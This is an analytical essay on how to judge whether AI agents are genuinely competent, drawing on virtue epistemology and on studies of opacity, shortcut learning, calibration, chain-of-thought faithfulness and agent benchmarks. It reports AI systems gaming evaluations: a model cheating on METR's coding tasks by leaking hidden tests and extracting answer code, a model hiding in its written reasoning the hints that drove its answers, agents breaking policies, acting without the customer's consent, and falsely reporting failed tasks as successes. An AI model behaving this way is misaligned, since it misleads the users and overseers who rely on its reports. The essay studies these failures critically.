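Their main example is a language model that works as a therapy assistant. If a patient tells it that he plans to hurt himself, the moral module might derive an obligation to assess the risk of self-harm, and the decision-making module would then choose the words. The modules are separate because moral reasons apply to actions under fairly general descriptions. There are moral reasons to assess a risk or to respect someone's privacy, but hardly any to produce one particular sequence of tokens.

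If the assistant simply changed the subject, a "Moral Advisor" would correct it. The advisor might be a person, a committee or another source of guidance. It identifies the wrong action, the type of action it expected instead and the reason. The system can then add a rule connecting that reason with that type of action. A reward or penalty would show only that the assistant had done badly, not which fact mattered.

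Jahn and colleagues report that two early implementations, one using reinforcement learning and the other a language model, show that the approach is feasible. They leave systematic testing to future work. They take an "as-if" approach to moral agency, designing the system to behave as a moral agent would without claiming that it is one.

Mantel's sub-competences show where such a system could still fail. The rules connect a reason with a type of action, but work only if the system correctly registers the relevant facts. If the assistant takes a patient's hint of suicide for a joke, no rule about self-harm applies. The system also has to determine whether a particular reply counts as assessing the risk, which Jahn and colleagues acknowledge is not trivial. Nor would the logic detect that a premise was true only by luck. If the payment agent applied Horty's rules to its mistaken finding of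 a diverted payment, it would derive an obligation to block the sham firm's payment and clearly record the wrong reason for doing so.

Whether GRACE acted for a reason also depends on which part of it we judge. The complete system may respond to the patient's danger even though the language model inside its decision-making module avoids a forbidden reply only because the guard would stop it. In that case, if the developers later remove the guard to make the assistant faster, they will be relying on a model that never responded to that danger.

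## Judging competences that were learned and cannot be inspected

A reviewer can read the rules in Horty's logic and see which prevailed, but most AI agents get their competence from training, and nobody can see it by inspecting the trained system. The neural network that started the current wave of deep learning, by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, had 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million weights, according to *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024). Later networks are far larger. Each neuron does arithmetic that a high-school student could follow, but there are too many neurons for anyone to grasp what they do together.

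A system can be opaque in different ways. A bank may keep the workings of its payment agent secret from customers, though its engineers know them. A user may not understand a system but can learn or ask about it if its makers do. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "essentially" opaque to people if their own limits make it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that many AI applications are opaque in this way even to their developers. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that a network's mathematics is fully open to view, since anyone with access can look up the weights. But people generally cannot interpret the weights in terms of the network's subject, such as tumours or payments.

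Humphreys's definition sets a high standard because it requires knowing *all* the relevant elements. Engineers might discover what mattered to one decision without understanding most of the network. An opaque competence, one whose workings neither its makers nor its users can state, may therefore become less opaque as research on how models work internally advances.

Opacity raises doubts about whether a system has a competence, whether anyone is entitled to say that it does, and whether the system can tell when its competence will fail. The answers can differ, since the payment agent could be skilled at finding a type of fraud that nobody has tested it on. The bank could also have excellent evidence of the agent's skill while the agent fails to notice that an update has scrambled the account file.

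### Skill without an account of it

Philosophers often use the example of a chicken-sexer, who quickly and accurately sorts day-old chicks by sex but cannot say how. Real chicken-sexers may be able to explain more than the example assumes, but fluent speakers also show that people can have a skill without being able to explain it. A child who says "I runned all the way home" learns from an adult's correction without hearing a rule about irregular verbs, and people spoke grammatically long before anyone wrote a grammar.

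*Deep Learning and Knowledge* draws on Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. Ryle's witty person can make good jokes and detect bad ones but has no recipe for doing either. A boy learning chess may recite the rules during his first games, but later follow them without thinking and even forget how to state them. AI researchers ran into the same problem in the 1970s, when they tried to build programs from human experts' rules. Many of the experts could not say what rules, if any, they were following.

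People can be competent without being able to state how they succeed, because competence is defined as a disposition to succeed reliably. There is no good reason to add that requirement for machines. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* concludes that deep learning produces know-how, because it can do things such as recognising images and translating, which are cases of know-how in people.

We can usually check whether a person knows how to do something by asking them to do it. If Francesca converses fluently in Italian, she knows how to speak it. This works partly because we know which human abilities go together. Someone who can discuss a film in Italian, for example, can almost certainly order lunch in it. We know less about which abilities go together in a neural network. Changing a few pixels too slightly for a person to notice has led a network to classify an elephant as a car, and a few sticky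 notes on a stop sign can keep a self-driving car's network from recognising it.

*Deep Learning and Knowledge* infers from such errors that self-driving cars are unlikely to become a reality. That was already hard to defend in 2024, when driverless taxis were carrying passengers in San Francisco and Phoenix. Strange errors are a reason to test a system under a wider range of conditions, but they do not show that it lacks competence.

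### Knowing how and knowing why

Know-how still lacks what *Deep Learning and Knowledge* calls "knowledge with a rationale". Leibniz observed that the Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn to night within 24 hours, but would have been wrong to expect this everywhere, as travellers to Nova Zembla, in the Arctic, found. More observations from Greece and Rome would not have revealed the exception, but a theory of the earth's rotation explains both the rule and where it fails. The theory also connects the corrected rule to other evidence, since observations of tides and pendulums support Newton's mechanics, which in turn supports the rule.

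The payment agent's rule about new account numbers has a rationale too. A clerk who knows why thieves change the numbers can see when the rule will stop working. If two banks merge and issue new numbers to thousands of honest customers, she will expect the new numbers to be weak evidence of fraud. An agent that has learned only that new numbers correlate with fraud may block all of those customers' payments.

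According to *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, deep learning generally does not provide a rationale for its outputs, and this should affect where people use it. A judge has to support a verdict with reasons that an appeal court can examine. An employer may have to defend a hiring decision against a candidate's claim of discrimination. A network that learned from past hiring decisions may have picked up their biases, and without an explicit rationale these may go unnoticed.

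Weather forecasting seems better suited to know-how. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes neural networks that researchers built with almost no scientific knowledge of the weather. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model. A farmer who wants to know whether it will rain does not need reasons for the forecast, and can soon find out whether it was right.

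The distinction is useful, but the rationale for a decision does not have to come from the system that suggested it. *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (Peters, 2024) notes that scientists can get ideas from an opaque model and then test them in the usual way. Similarly, if the bank's agent flags an invoice for reasons nobody understands, a clerk can look up the payee and find that no such firm exists, which gives the bank a rationale for withholding the money.

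This works only for the cases that people later examine. If an employer's network rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a manager reads the other 100 applications, the manager can give a rationale for each person hired, but nobody can give one for the 900 rejections.

### What a good record entitles people to believe

The payment agent's record of past decisions is the obvious evidence of its competence. Duede calls this kind of evidence "brute inductive" and argues that it cannot by itself justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. The general record of deep learning is little help because nobody knows how many attempts to train a model have failed. A particular model's record on test data excluded from its training is more relevant, but Duede thinks it is still not enough.

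Training can produce many models that score equally well on the test data but behave differently in use, which is called underspecification. Each type of unusual case may also be too rare to appear in a test, although unusual cases as a whole are common. If one order in 10,000 is of a type that the payment agent always gets wrong, a test of 1,000 orders has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of them.

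Engineers cannot test a bridge in every possible storm, but they can use its structure to calculate what it will withstand. Duede argues that opacity usually prevents scientists from predicting a deep learning model's behavior this way. He thinks they can still be justified in relying on one, but that the justification differs from those for relying on an instrument or an expert. Opacity does not matter when people can verify the outputs independently.

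Koskinen asks who can answer for an opaque system. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them, in the sense of trust that can be betrayed. When they use an instrument they do not understand, they trust the people who designed it and do understand it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. Koskinen argues that if an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it, so scientists who rely on it have nobody to trust.

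Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend computational reliabilism, on which scientists may rely on an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. The evidence can include validation, expert knowledge, the history of the process's use and tests of whether results hold when assumptions change. Koskinen accepts that this describes current practice well, but objects that the view does not distinguish reliance from trust or specify who is responsible.

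Peters replies that taking responsibility does not require full understanding. Parents are commonly liable for the damage a three-year-old does, though they do not fully understand why he acts that way, and his brain is more complex than any existing AI system. Scientists do not fully understand their own minds or their colleagues' minds either. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody, not even the scientist, could take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions. Peters proposes that people can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also warns that Koskinen's standard could excuse companies from responsibility for the systems they build.

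Peters is right about responsibility, but people can be liable for something without being able to vouch for it. The parents may have to pay for a neighbour's broken window, but that doesn't give her reason to think her other windows are safe. The comparison with scientists is closer, since people do rely on the judgment of colleagues whose minds they cannot inspect. But they have long experience of how human judgment fails, for example through tiredness, ambition or wishful thinking, and much less experience of how a new network fails.

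Peters's condition also requires the system to be reliable, so someone still has to establish that it is, which again raises Duede's question about what a record can show. The payment agent's record supports relying on it for orders like those it has already processed, as long as they keep coming from similar sources. The record supports much less confidence when the agent faces a new country, a new scanner or a thief who has studied it, and how much less depends on why the agent has been succeeding.

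In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) also ask for more than past accuracy. For AI agents that gather, create and pass on information, they base trust on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. For the payment agent, falsifiability could mean that the bank states in advance which failures would show that the agent lacks the claimed competence.

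### Clever Hans and the grey border

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping in response to small movements that people unconsciously made when he reached the right number.

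Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a similar shortcut in an image classifier that scored well at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its data had a source tag in the corner, and the classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised a horse after the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the picture.

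Newer models also learn shortcuts. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model on questions that came with a hint at a wrong answer, and rewarded it for giving that answer. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time. Because they planted the hints, the result shows how thoroughly a model can learn a shortcut but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

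A longer test record may not reveal that an agent is using a shortcut. Suppose every forged order in a test has a grey border and no genuine order does. An agent that examines signatures and an agent that looks for borders could both get a perfect score, whether the test has 100 orders or a million. Both agents would be certain to produce this record, so it gives no reason to think the bank has one rather than the other.

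Usually the cue matches the right answer only imperfectly. If 2% of forgeries lack a border, a test with 100 forgeries will contain about two that distinguish the agents. The border agent then catches about 98, an excellent score, and its misses look like bad luck. The shortcut becomes visible in the score only when borders stop predicting forgeries so well, either because conditions change or because the engineers vary the borders on purpose.

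Examining the training data can give an earlier warning, since people can often understand the data even if they cannot understand the model. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* reports Emily Sullivan's discussion of Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records but had unexpected trouble predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing did not distinguish patients who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, not just the development of disease.

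Sullivan argues that knowledge of the data can therefore support or undermine confidence in an opaque model. In the same way, the bank's engineers could look through the training scans and notice the borders. But they would have to recognise the border as a possible cue, and a network may use a pattern that nobody thinks to look for.

### Whether the agent can tell when it will fail

An agent that recognised when its usual cues had become unreliable could pass those cases to someone else. Sosa's highest grade of performance, full aptness, requires something like this. *Hoops and Barns* (Kelp, Boult and colleagues, 2017) quotes him as saying that an archer's shot is fully apt if it is "guided to aptness through the agent's reflectively apt risk assessment". This means that the archer's competence leads her to judge correctly that her shot would be apt, and that this judgment guides the shot.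 If she judges the risk correctly but tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot, the shot may be apt but is not fully apt.

Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, applies the same idea to suspending judgment. To suspend judgment properly, a person has to consider her skill, her present shape and her situation, and intentionally refrain from answering if she is not likely enough to be right. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility*, gives the example of someone looking at a car at dusk. She can safely judge that it is a car, but should suspend judgment about whether it is black, because dark blue looks black in that light. A payment agent suspends judgment in this sense if it holds an order because the scan is too blurred to read, but not if it leaves the order undecided because its program crashed.

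Kelp and colleagues argue that Sosa's definition of full aptness requires too much. They compare three basketball players who take the same shot from just inside the range within which they are reliable enough.

- Player A knows that he is within his range and shoots because of it.
- Player B does not know how far his range extends, and might easily have shot from too far away.
- Player C judges his range as well as A does, but an angry fan has thrown a tomato that would have made him miss. A man in the row in front happens to stand up, and the tomato hits him instead.

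All three score. A coach could reasonably criticise B for taking a shot that might have been out of his range. But C's shot seems as good as A's, and a coach would be more likely to criticise a player who turned round before every shot to look for tomatoes than to criticise C. On Sosa's account, however, C's shot is not fully apt, because he could easily have missed.

Sosa could allow a fully apt performance to carry some negligible risks, such as the tomato. Kelp and colleagues think this would solve the problem with C, but they argue that Sosa could then no longer use the safety requirement to explain why Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn when he is surrounded by fakes. Brogaard reports that Sosa's later account requires safety only for a still higher grade of knowledge, "securely" reflective knowledge. This lets C's shot be fully apt, but it also seems to let Henry have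 every grade of knowledge except the highest.

The example suggests a limit on what an AI agent's makers should expect it to monitor. The bank can fault the payment agent for not noticing that half the entries in the account file are blank, because checking the file is part of doing the job well. It can hardly fault the agent for not foreseeing a power cut that an electrician prevented at the last moment. The engineers may still want to guard against power cuts, but the risk of one does not make the agent's decisions any worse.

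Machine-learning researchers study a related property, calibration. A system is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Calibration alone is not enough for full aptness. Suppose the payment agent, which gets 99% of large payments right but only 75% of small invoices, reports its average of 95% every time. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but its reports don't help the bank decide which payments to send to a clerk. Reporting 99% for large payments and 75% for small invoices would also be calibrated, and would be far more useful for that decision.

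An agent's confidence must also guide what it does. An agent that reports 60% confidence and releases a large payment anyway is like the archer who tosses a coin. Developers can unintentionally encourage such guessing by counting only correct answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) illustrates the problem with two of OpenAI's 2025 models on a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
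|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

If only correct answers count, o4-mini is slightly better. If each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. GPT-5-thinking-mini's abstentions also do not look random. If it would have got about 24% right by answering everything, abstaining on a random 52% of the questions would have left it with about 12% correct. It got 22%, which suggests that it mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. This is some evidence that it is competent at judging its own risk, at least on questions of this type.

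An agent's competence to assess risk may fail at the same time as the competence it monitors. If the payment agent learned from its training data that grey borders mean fraud, it may also have learned to be confident when it sees one. It will then block an honest customer's order that comes through the faulty scanner, and report high confidence. This is why it matters that Sosa requires the assessment of risk itself to succeed through competence. The bank therefore also has to test the agent's confidence on orders from new conditions, not only on orders like the old ones.

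### Right actions with wrong explanations

Many AI agents can also explain their actions, which seems to offer a way around their opacity. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested how well a language model's explanations match its results. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model read measurements of a system, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting the system, chose a change and saw the result.

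One task was to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. The model received only indirect measurements of the hardware, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its cache, a small, fast memory. The other task was to adjust the training of a small image classifier by choosing among 24 changes to the settings. For this task, the model received direct measurements, such as the classifier's errors during training.

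Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if the result improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurement the model had named changed as its hypothesis predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting a classifier's training | 60% | 90% |

If both percentages in a row cover the same rounds, the model acted successfully but gave an incorrect explanation in at least 31% of rounds in the first task. In the second task, it gave a correct explanation but acted unsuccessfully in at least 30% of rounds.

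In an example of the first pattern, the model proposed making a program called jacobi-2d process several pieces of data at once, hypothesizing that this would reduce cache misses. The program became faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.17% to 22.18%, so fewer misses cannot have been the cause. In an example of the second pattern, the model correctly identified that a change of training method had made the classifier's training unstable. It then limited the size of the updates, but the classifier's error on held-back data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

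There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The best speed-up for jacobi-2d was only about 1.3%. As Chacón Sartori acknowledges, a measurement can also change in the predicted way by coincidence, or fail to change even though the explanation is right. An appendix reports further tests that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. In those tests, the mean rate of successful actions was at most 33%, and the paper does not explain how this fits with the 72%.

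Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions are not properly based on its explanations. The first pattern gives this some support, since the model's success did not come about in the way it described. But a person can act on a false theory and succeed by luck, and the action is still based on the theory. The second pattern gives even less support. A doctor who diagnoses an illness correctly and prescribes a treatment that fails has still acted on her diagnosis. Limiting the updates is a sensible response to unstable training, so the model may have chosen it because of its explanation. Testing this would require changing the explanation and seeing whether the action changed too.

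### How often models say what moved them

An explanation of why a compiler setting works is about the program, not the model that chose the setting. Researchers separately ask whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what led the model to its answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

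On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The model that had learned to follow hints to wrong answers mentioned them less than 2% of the time in most training set-ups. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. For example, the researchers asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave plausible reasoning each time. The researchers found this type of unfaithfulness in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

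So the same Claude model looked almost perfectly faithful on one measure and mostly unfaithful on the other. These results are compatible, because a model can be consistent across a pair of questions and still not mention a hint that influenced its answer. Both studies used short questions that a model may be able to answer without writing out any steps. When a model can solve a harder problem only by working through the steps, the written steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer.

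People also leave things out. Peters notes that scientists may unwittingly justify their conclusions afterward with reasons that did not determine them. That weakens the case for holding machines to a special standard, but it does not make the payment agent's statements more informative.

Suppose the engineers think there is a 20% chance that a grey border caused the agent to block a certain order, and the agent's reasoning mentions only the account number. Suppose also that the reasoning would mention the border in 25% of the cases where the border caused the block, and never otherwise. The probability that the border caused the block then falls only to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.80), or about 16%. If the reasoning had mentioned the border, the engineers would know that the border caused the block.

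The stated reason can still be useful to the bank even if it did not cause the agent's decision. A clerk can check whether the account number differs from the one on file and whether that justifies holding the money. If both are true, the bank can give the customer that reason for the block, but it still does not know whether the agent would catch a thief whose order has no border.

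## Tests that look behind an agent's success rate

When an AI agent gets the right result in the wrong way, evaluators have to decide how to score it, and their decision can change the score a great deal. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published three very different measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs.

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as raising one's score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or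 using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
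| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The figure of over 270 hours reflects an outcome norm, under which a run succeeds if the model passes the tests by any means. The figure of 11.3 hours comes from METR's standard method and reflects a modest performance norm, under which a run succeeds only if the model passes without cheating. This norm doesn't distinguish successes that came from skill from those that came from luck.

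The 71-hour figure is meant to measure competence. Discarding a run in which the model steals the answer treats the model as not having attempted the task, much as Harding and Sharadin discard an output when the model was not trying to do what the evaluator wanted to measure. Such a run doesn't show whether the model could have found the answer itself.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if we discard those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. If it had tried those five tasks honestly, it would have solved between none and all of them, so its honest success rate is between 30% and 80%. The 60% figure is correct only if it would have done as well on those five as on the others, which is doubtful if models tend to cheat when they are stuck.

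METR considers none of its three figures robust, because they depend so heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. If METR overlooks a cheating run, that run counts as a success under all three methods. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might change the 11.3-hour figure even if the model's ability stayed the same. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that method is so wide. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR instead relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

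METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. If a later model had a much lower cheating rate, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Evaluators can apply a performance norm that excludes cheating only when they can detect the cheating.

### Rules broken in successful runs

Many jobs have rules that an agent can break in less blatant ways than stealing an answer. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, gives the agent company policies and a simulated customer, played by another language model, who wants to change a flight or return an order. It scores a run mainly by whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

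Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, went back over the runs that τ-bench scores as successes. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, running each model four times on every task. GPT-5 then acted as judge, reading each transcript together with the policies and the expected result. In their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a success counts only if the agent

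- followed the policies,
- described the policies correctly,
- did what it claimed to have done,
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately,
- respected the customer's stated wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

They call a success that fails any of these conditions a corrupt success.

| Model and task area | Success rate on τ-bench | Success rate with all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes |
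|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The choice of norm changes which model looks better. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on results but loses to it once the six conditions apply. The conditions also lower consistency scores. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58% of the retail tasks but did so without a violation on only 24%, and no other model exceeded 24%.

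In one airline run, Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to the right flight but told him it left at 5 p.m., when it actually left at 11 p.m. When the airline's system rejected the voucher he had chosen, the agent switched to his gift card without asking him. The run got full marks because using the gift card matched the benchmark's expected result. In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found she had a regular membership, then passed her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. This run also got full marks, because the task called for no changes to the database and none were made.

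Only part of the gap in the table reflects a difference between results and the way the agent reached them. A customer's wrongly believing that his flight leaves at five is a bad result, and an outcome norm with a wider aim, such as leaving the customer correctly informed, would catch it. Switching to the gift card without asking is different, because the agent charged the right card and only the procedure was wrong. A bank that finds a large gap should therefore check whether it has defined its aim too narrowly before concluding that the agent is incompetent.

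Corrupt successes also differ from lucky ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking may have changed the booking skilfully but described it badly. An agent can also follow every rule and reach the right result by luck, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour. They also acknowledge that it treats every violation, however minor, as equally disqualifying, and that it can't cover unwritten rules.

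A review of all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged confirmed between 94% and 95% of the flags for each model. False alarms therefore explain little of the gap, at least for airline tasks. But the review covered only flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 58 runs with perfect scores, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. The rules included asking for confirmation, checking the result after an action and using certain tools. Some of the violations had no effect on the result. The models and rules also differ from those of Cao and colleagues, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

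### Successes that the benchmark caused

In some of the 131 cases reviewed, the agent also succeeded because of faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a cheap ticket that the airline's policy does not allow her to cancel. The agent is supposed to refuse, and any change to the database counts as a failure.

GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance. It then offered to book the customer a new flight, which the policy allows. She agreed, but the program playing her ended the conversation in the same message as her "yes". The agent never got a turn to make the booking, so the database stayed unchanged. The run therefore got full marks, but it would have scored zero if the agent had made the legitimate booking.

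This success resembles that of Sosa's archer, who hit the target because of a second gust. The benchmark's rule against any change to the database would have made good work count as a failure, but the conversation happened to end before the agent made a change. (The agent had also tried to transfer the customer to a human colleague after she had refused, so the run was a corrupt success as well.) Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in a run with a grieving widower, where the agent confirmed a $771 booking but never got to make it.

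### Agents that report success after failing

A benchmark can check the database to see what the agent did, but a company that uses an agent with real customers may have little besides the agent's own report. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task that it has not. This differs from corrupt success, in which the agent does reach the right final state, but by a bad route.

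Advani collected 9,876 published τ²-bench runs from eight families of models. He sorted the 1,730 failed runs by matching phrases in the agent's last message, such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". He classed 616 (36%) as false successes and 753 as honest failures, and the rest were unclear. People checked 200 of these labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. False successes made up about 6% of all runs, so a company is more likely to encounter them with an agent that fails often.

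The share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. It may be harder for an agent to claim a repair when the customer can see that her phone still doesn't work. Advani presents this only as a hypothesis, because telecoms was the only area of its kind and may differ from the others in other ways.

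In AppWorld, a second benchmark, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. Some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani could identify their false claims without interpreting wording. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry (75.8%), the agent had written "success". The agents used older models, including GPT-4o. Advani excluded two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish.

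Companies often ask a language model to read an agent's transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested such judges using AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score across five judge models and several prompts was 0.64. Giving a judge the full task specification did not help.

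The judges seem to have trusted the agent's confident closing message. Four of the five did better when Advani removed it, and the best score came from a test without that message. Judges also rated failed runs as more complete when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure.

The judges' poor result on AppWorld, a best AUROC of 0.54, is weaker evidence. Advani's test had no true successes and compared false successes with honest failures. But he asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" in both groups. A perfect judge would therefore have given both groups the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5.

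A simple statistical detector did much better than the judges on τ²-bench. It uses only the words and word pairs in the transcript, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. A company that checked the 10% of runs the detector rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. About half of the runs it checked would be false alarms.

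But this detector relies on something like the grey border, namely phrases that go with false success in its training data but have no bearing on whether a refund went through. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style reversed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. He recommends using the detector to choose which runs a person should look at, and checking the state of the system directly where errors are serious. The bank, for instance, can look in its ledger to see whether a payment stopped.

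Cao and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, but Advani's results don't directly apply to their study. Their judge looked for specific violations in runs that had already passed the database check, and human reviewers confirmed most of the violations it found in the airline runs.

### Planting the right answer and a wrong one

Agents that can search the web can find published answers to the questions evaluators test them on. A transcript may reveal that an agent came across an answer, but not whether its success depended on it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* addresses this problem by changing one condition at a time.

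Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, present AcquaBench, which uses questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answers the same question in three conditions. In the CLEAN condition, it has only the information the benchmark is meant to provide. In the GOLD condition, one source also contains a sentence stating the right answer. In the SHAM condition, the same source contains the same sentence, but with a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

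One question is who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. Without the planted sentence, a model wrongly credited Resnais and two other people. It answered correctly when a source credited Alain Robbe-Grillet, but when the source credited somebody else, the model gave that name instead.

The main test runs each of its 135 questions in four versions, which differ in how the model gets its sources, such as by a search, from a memory store or in a message from another agent. This makes 540 runs per model in each condition.

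| Model | No answer planted | Right answer planted | Wrong answer planted | Right minus none | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 points | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 points | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 points | 19.1 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

"Right minus none" measures how much a model's score rises when the right answer becomes available. By itself, a rise doesn't prove that the model used the answer, because the extra sentence might help in another way, such as by drawing attention to the relevant source. "Right minus wrong" rules this out because only the planted value differs between the two conditions. A gap of 19.1 to 25.9 points therefore means that the models' success depended on which value was planted.

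That gap combines two effects, since the right answer helps the models and the wrong one misleads them. The models scored 7 to 8 points lower with a wrong answer planted than with none. The rest of the gap may not be due entirely to the right answer, because the comparison with no planted answer again includes any effect of adding a sentence.

The planted answers also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-14B without them, but 0.6 points lower when both had access to the right answer, a gap too small to show that the order had reversed. An evaluator who saw only the scores with planted answers would have had no reason to prefer the larger model.

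In a harder version with 36 questions, no single source contained the answer. One source might say that a film was dedicated to a person identified by a code, and another that the code stood for Sam Phillips. The two models tested on it still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the right answer than with a wrong one. A detector that looked for a single source covering both the question and the model's answer had worked well in the main test, but it no longer recognised these cases. An evaluator who searches transcripts for a page containing the answer would miss an agent that combined two pages to get it.

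AcquaBench shows that agents depend on planted answers, but whether that is a fault depends on the evaluator's aim. Copying the answer is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure reasoning from given passages. But if the agent's job is to find out who wrote a screenplay, reading a page that names the writer is the obvious method, and the remaining question is whether the agent can tell a reliable page from an unreliable one.

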